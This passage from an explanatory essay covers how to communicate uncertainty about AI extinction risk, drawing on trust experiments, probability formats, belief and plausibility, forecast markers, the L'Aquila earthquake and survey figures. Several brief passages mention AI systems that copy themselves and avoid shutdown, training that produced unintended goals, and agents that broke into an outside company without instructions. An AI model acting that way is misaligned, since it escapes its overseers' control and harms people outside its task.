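In the first, 1,122 people read about one of three topics, such as unemployment in the United Kingdom. One group read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw a vague caveat instead, that there was "some uncertainty" and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The other two topics had equivalent versions, and the results below combine all three.

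| What people read | Trust in the number (1–7) | Trust in the source (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and a vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Trust fell slightly when a range was added, which could have been chance, but the vague caveat lowered trust in the number by a full point. A second experiment confirmed the effect on trust in the number but not the fall in trust in the source.

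These experiments concerned facts that someone could in principle check, not forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the case of AI. In a study of 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, some read projections of future deaths from COVID-19, and giving a range again had very little effect on trust. But the paper also cites an earlier study in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists.

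For AI, this suggests that "nobody really knows" is a poor way to admit uncertainty. Readers would learn more, and might trust the writer more, if they read that a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

But this range differs in kind from the one for unemployment. Statisticians calculated the unemployment range to allow for the limits of their survey, and the true number probably lies inside it. The range of 1% to 25% contains the middle half of people's opinions, which need not include the true risk. A writer who says only that the risk is "between 1% and 25%" presents a spread of opinion as if it were a margin of error.

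Readers may also pay little attention to how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range given for unemployment, people considered the number about equally uncertain. A reader might not notice that the range for AI is unusually wide without something to compare it with.

### "1 in 10" or "10%"

Many people find counts easier to reason with than percentages. In the 1990s the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people solved problems about medical tests much more often when the problems gave numbers of patients instead of percentages. The same method works for AI. For example, someone can count imaginary worlds to see how a warning incident should change her view.

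That evidence is about calculation and doesn't show that a reader who sees a single figure understands "1 in 10" better than "10%". For a disease, "1 in 10" means that one patient in every ten gets it. Humanity will either go extinct or not, so a reader may reasonably ask what the ten are. They are situations about which the forecaster felt equally unsure, and she would expect about one of them to end in disaster, but they are harder to picture than ten patients.

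The "1 in" format also makes small risks hard to compare, because a larger number means a smaller risk. Some people think that 1 in 200 is more dangerous than 1 in 100. Keeping the second number the same is clearer. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the superforecasters' median for extinction was about 4 in 1,000 and the AI experts' was 30 in 1,000.

Readers react differently to a chance of dying than to the equivalent chance of survival, whichever format a writer uses. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both, which a writer reporting a forecast of extinction could do in one sentence: "She puts the chance at 10%, which leaves a 90% chance that it does not happen."

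### Belief and plausibility

A single probability doesn't show whether a forecaster has weighed a lot of evidence or hardly any. To show this, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two more numbers in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, belief and plausibility. Both come from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Belief in this sense differs from credence, which is a person's overall probability.

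Lohn's example is a die with three hidden faces. A player has seen that one of the other three has a star and two are blank. She wants to know how likely she is to roll a star.

- Only one face certainly has a star, so her belief is 1/6, or about 17%.
- Two faces certainly have no star, so the plausibility is 1 − 2/6 = 4/6, or about 67%.

The gap between her belief and the plausibility is 3/6, the share of faces she hasn't seen. If she turns the die and finds another blank, the plausibility falls to 3/6 and her belief stays at 1/6. If she finds a star, her belief rises to 2/6 and the plausibility stays at 4/6. Once she has seen every face, both numbers equal the ordinary probability.

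Lohn applies this to a claim that AI has a 25% chance of causing extinction by 2100. He divides a forecaster's view into evidence for the claim, evidence against it and ignorance, which together make up 100%. To get a probability, he divides the evidence for by the total evidence, ignoring the ignorance. Two very different forecasters can then both say 25%:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
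|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster with full evidence | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Forecaster with almost none | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

Two forecasters can both put the risk of catastrophe at 25% for different reasons. One thinks that she knows everything relevant and that chance will decide the rest, while the other thinks that hardly anyone knows anything yet. Readers can't tell from the number alone which view a forecaster holds. The difference matters because more research would be a waste of money if the first forecaster were right, but could be very valuable if the second were.

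Lohn suggests that some disagreements about AI may be of this kind. At the start of the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's median was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.1%. By his arithmetic, both groups could have had the same belief of 0.05% and differed only in how much evidence they saw against a catastrophe. He acknowledges that nobody asked them about this, and that their stated reasons suggest their beliefs did differ.

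When belief and plausibility are far apart, they give a decision-maker little to act on. The AI restriction described earlier is worth imposing if the risk of catastrophe is above 0.2%. If belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%, the evidence doesn't show whether the risk is above that threshold. The official still has to accept or reject the restriction, so she needs a single probability.

That probability depends on how she treats what she doesn't know. Lohn's method sets the hidden faces aside, which makes the chance of a star one in three. If she instead assumes that each hidden face has a 50% chance of having a star, the chance is 2.5 in 6, or about 42%. For the die, the two methods give fairly similar answers. For the forecaster with almost no evidence, the second method gives about 50% instead of 25%, and either figure comes almost entirely from the method rather than the evidence.

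Combining several experts' views causes similar trouble. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. If the rest of each expert's belief reflects ignorance, their combined belief is 32%, because each adds evidence that the other lacks. If the rest reflects evidence against catastrophe, the combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn calls this variety of results an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful for people who read the same papers.

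Plausibility is also easy to misread. A headline calling extinction "99.7% plausible" would terrify people, even though the number mostly reflects how little anyone knows. Lohn himself expects high plausibility figures might lead to more aggressive policy.

His practical advice is more useful than the arithmetic. He recommends that anyone who asks an expert for the probability of a catastrophe also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert can answer both questions in ordinary words.

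### Conditions and markers

A forecaster can be fairly sure of one part of an argument and very unsure of another. For example, she might be confident that people could not stop a hostile superintelligence but have no idea whether anyone will build one. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise rating a cause and its effect separately in such cases, especially when the effect would be very serious. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is possible can still see what the forecaster expects if it is built.

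People drop the "if" when they repeat conditional statements, as many outlets did when Anthropic wrote about slowing down AI development. Putting the condition first may help, because it is harder to cut from "If companies race, the risk is 30%" than from "The risk is 30% if companies race".

A forecaster can also name a marker, an event observable before any catastrophe that would change her estimate. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10%, and her marker is that independent testers find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down by the end of 2028. She gives this finding a 20% chance and says it would raise her estimate to 26%.

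Her present 10% has to be the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is:

0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% = 10%.

So she should lower her estimate to 6% if 2028 ends without such a finding. If she would still say 10% then, her present estimate should be about 13%. Publishing these numbers in advance would let readers see whether her forecast gains or loses support within a few years.

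Markers work only if people can agree on whether they have happened. Budescu and colleagues point out that readers of an IPCC sentence about a "large abrupt" change in ocean currents may disagree about what counts as large or abrupt, as well as about the probability. A marker such as "AI shows dangerous autonomy" is similarly vague, so both sides could claim to have been right.

Smaller disasters could also serve as markers, and the Automatic AI Risks Outlook covers losses starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives, according to Harford.

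Even a precise marker can measure the wrong thing. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without seriously considering whether people would meet it with mainframes or with laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a marker for self-copying AI would give no warning of a catastrophe that began another way.

### L'Aquila: reassurance that claimed too much

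People who fear raising a false alarm may reassure the public more than the evidence justifies. In early 2009, a long series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, in central Italy. A local technician alarmed residents by predicting a large earthquake from radon measurements, a method seismologists considered unproven.

On 31 March, a government commission of experts met in L'Aquila. According to its minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a repeat of the city's devastating 1703 earthquake was unlikely in the short term, but that nobody could rule it out. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, sounded much more certain in a television interview recorded before the meeting. He said that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed with the reporter that residents could relax with a glass of wine.

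In the early hours of 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people. Families in the area traditionally spent the night outdoors after a tremor, and relatives later testified that some victims had stayed inside because of the official reassurance.

De Bernardinis had turned "unlikely" into "no danger", and the reason he gave was wrong. Small tremors don't use up the energy of a large earthquake, since a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases nearly 3,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 4 tremor. A series of tremors usually ends without a large earthquake, but it temporarily makes one more likely.

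In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter. Prosecutors had accused the seven of assessing the risk badly and giving false reassurance, but many scientists abroad protested that Italy was punishing them for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

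The earthquake doesn't prove that the risk on 31 March was high, because unlikely events sometimes happen. The reassurance would have been just as inaccurate if the tremors had faded. An official could have said, "A large earthquake this week is unlikely, but the tremors make it more likely than usual. If you live in an old building, decide now where you would go." This would have given people a reason to sleep outside if they wanted to, without predicting a disaster.

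The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Someone who says "AI is safe" claims to know the answer, while "Researchers have found no evidence that present models could cause extinction" only describes the evidence. Even people who warn about AI can overstate a reassurance, as Coxon did when he said there was "no risk of extinction" right now.

### Rewriting a sentence

Consider the sentence "Experts say there is a 10% chance AI kills everyone." Before rewriting it, a journalist has to find out where the number came from. If the source is Hubinger's post, "experts" is wrong, because he was giving his own view. Suppose that the source is the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. The survey supports the following:

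| Part of the claim | What the survey supports |
|---|---|
| Evidence status | Researchers' judgement, based mainly on argument about future systems |
| Event | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Window | No time limit |
| Condition | None stated |
| Source | AI researchers (1,580 responses to 19,874 invitations) |
| Range of dissent | A quarter said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more |

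A headline has room for only some of this:

> Half of AI researchers polled see 10%+ risk that AI ends or permanently disempowers humanity

This version corrects the event and the source, and readers can see from "half" that many researchers gave a lower figure. It doesn't mention the evidence status, the missing time limit and condition, the low response rate or how widely the answers vary. It is also rather long, and an editor who cut "or permanently disempowers" to shorten it would bring back the original mistake. If space is very tight, it is safer to drop the number and write "AI researchers disagree widely on risk to humanity's future."

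A paragraph can include all six parts:

> In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more. The question set no time limit and did not specify what governments or companies would do. Only about 8% of the researchers invited took part. Their answers are personal judgements about AI that nobody has built yet, and AI has never caused harm on this scale.

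The paragraph has no room for the reasons behind the estimates or for what other groups think. Readers also don't learn that the answers might have been different if AI Impacts had worded the question differently. An official deciding on a policy needs more of this, so a briefing note might say:

> No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The argument that one could concerns systems more capable than today's, the evidence is limited, and specialists disagree widely. In a 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 10%, with no time limit. The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, and about 8% of those invited replied. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimates for extinction alone by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. These estimates do not show how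 much any policy would reduce the risk, so anyone choosing a policy would need separate forecasts with and without it. Evidence for the risk includes experiments in which training produced unintended goals, and an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents broke into an outside company without instructions to do so. However, that incident did limited damage, and people may learn to control AI as it improves. We would raise our assessment of the risk if independent testers found a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. We would lower it if tests on several generations of more capable models showed that developers could reliably find and correct unintended goals.

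If a panel writes the note, each member should write down an estimate before the panel meets. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so discussing the risk first could hide disagreement that the official needs to know about.

Even this note leaves out most of the reasoning on both sides, so an official who wants to judge the arguments will have to read them. It also can't include answers to questions that weren't in the survey. If a minister wants an estimate of the risk of extinction by 2036 under present policies, someone will have to ask the researchers for one.
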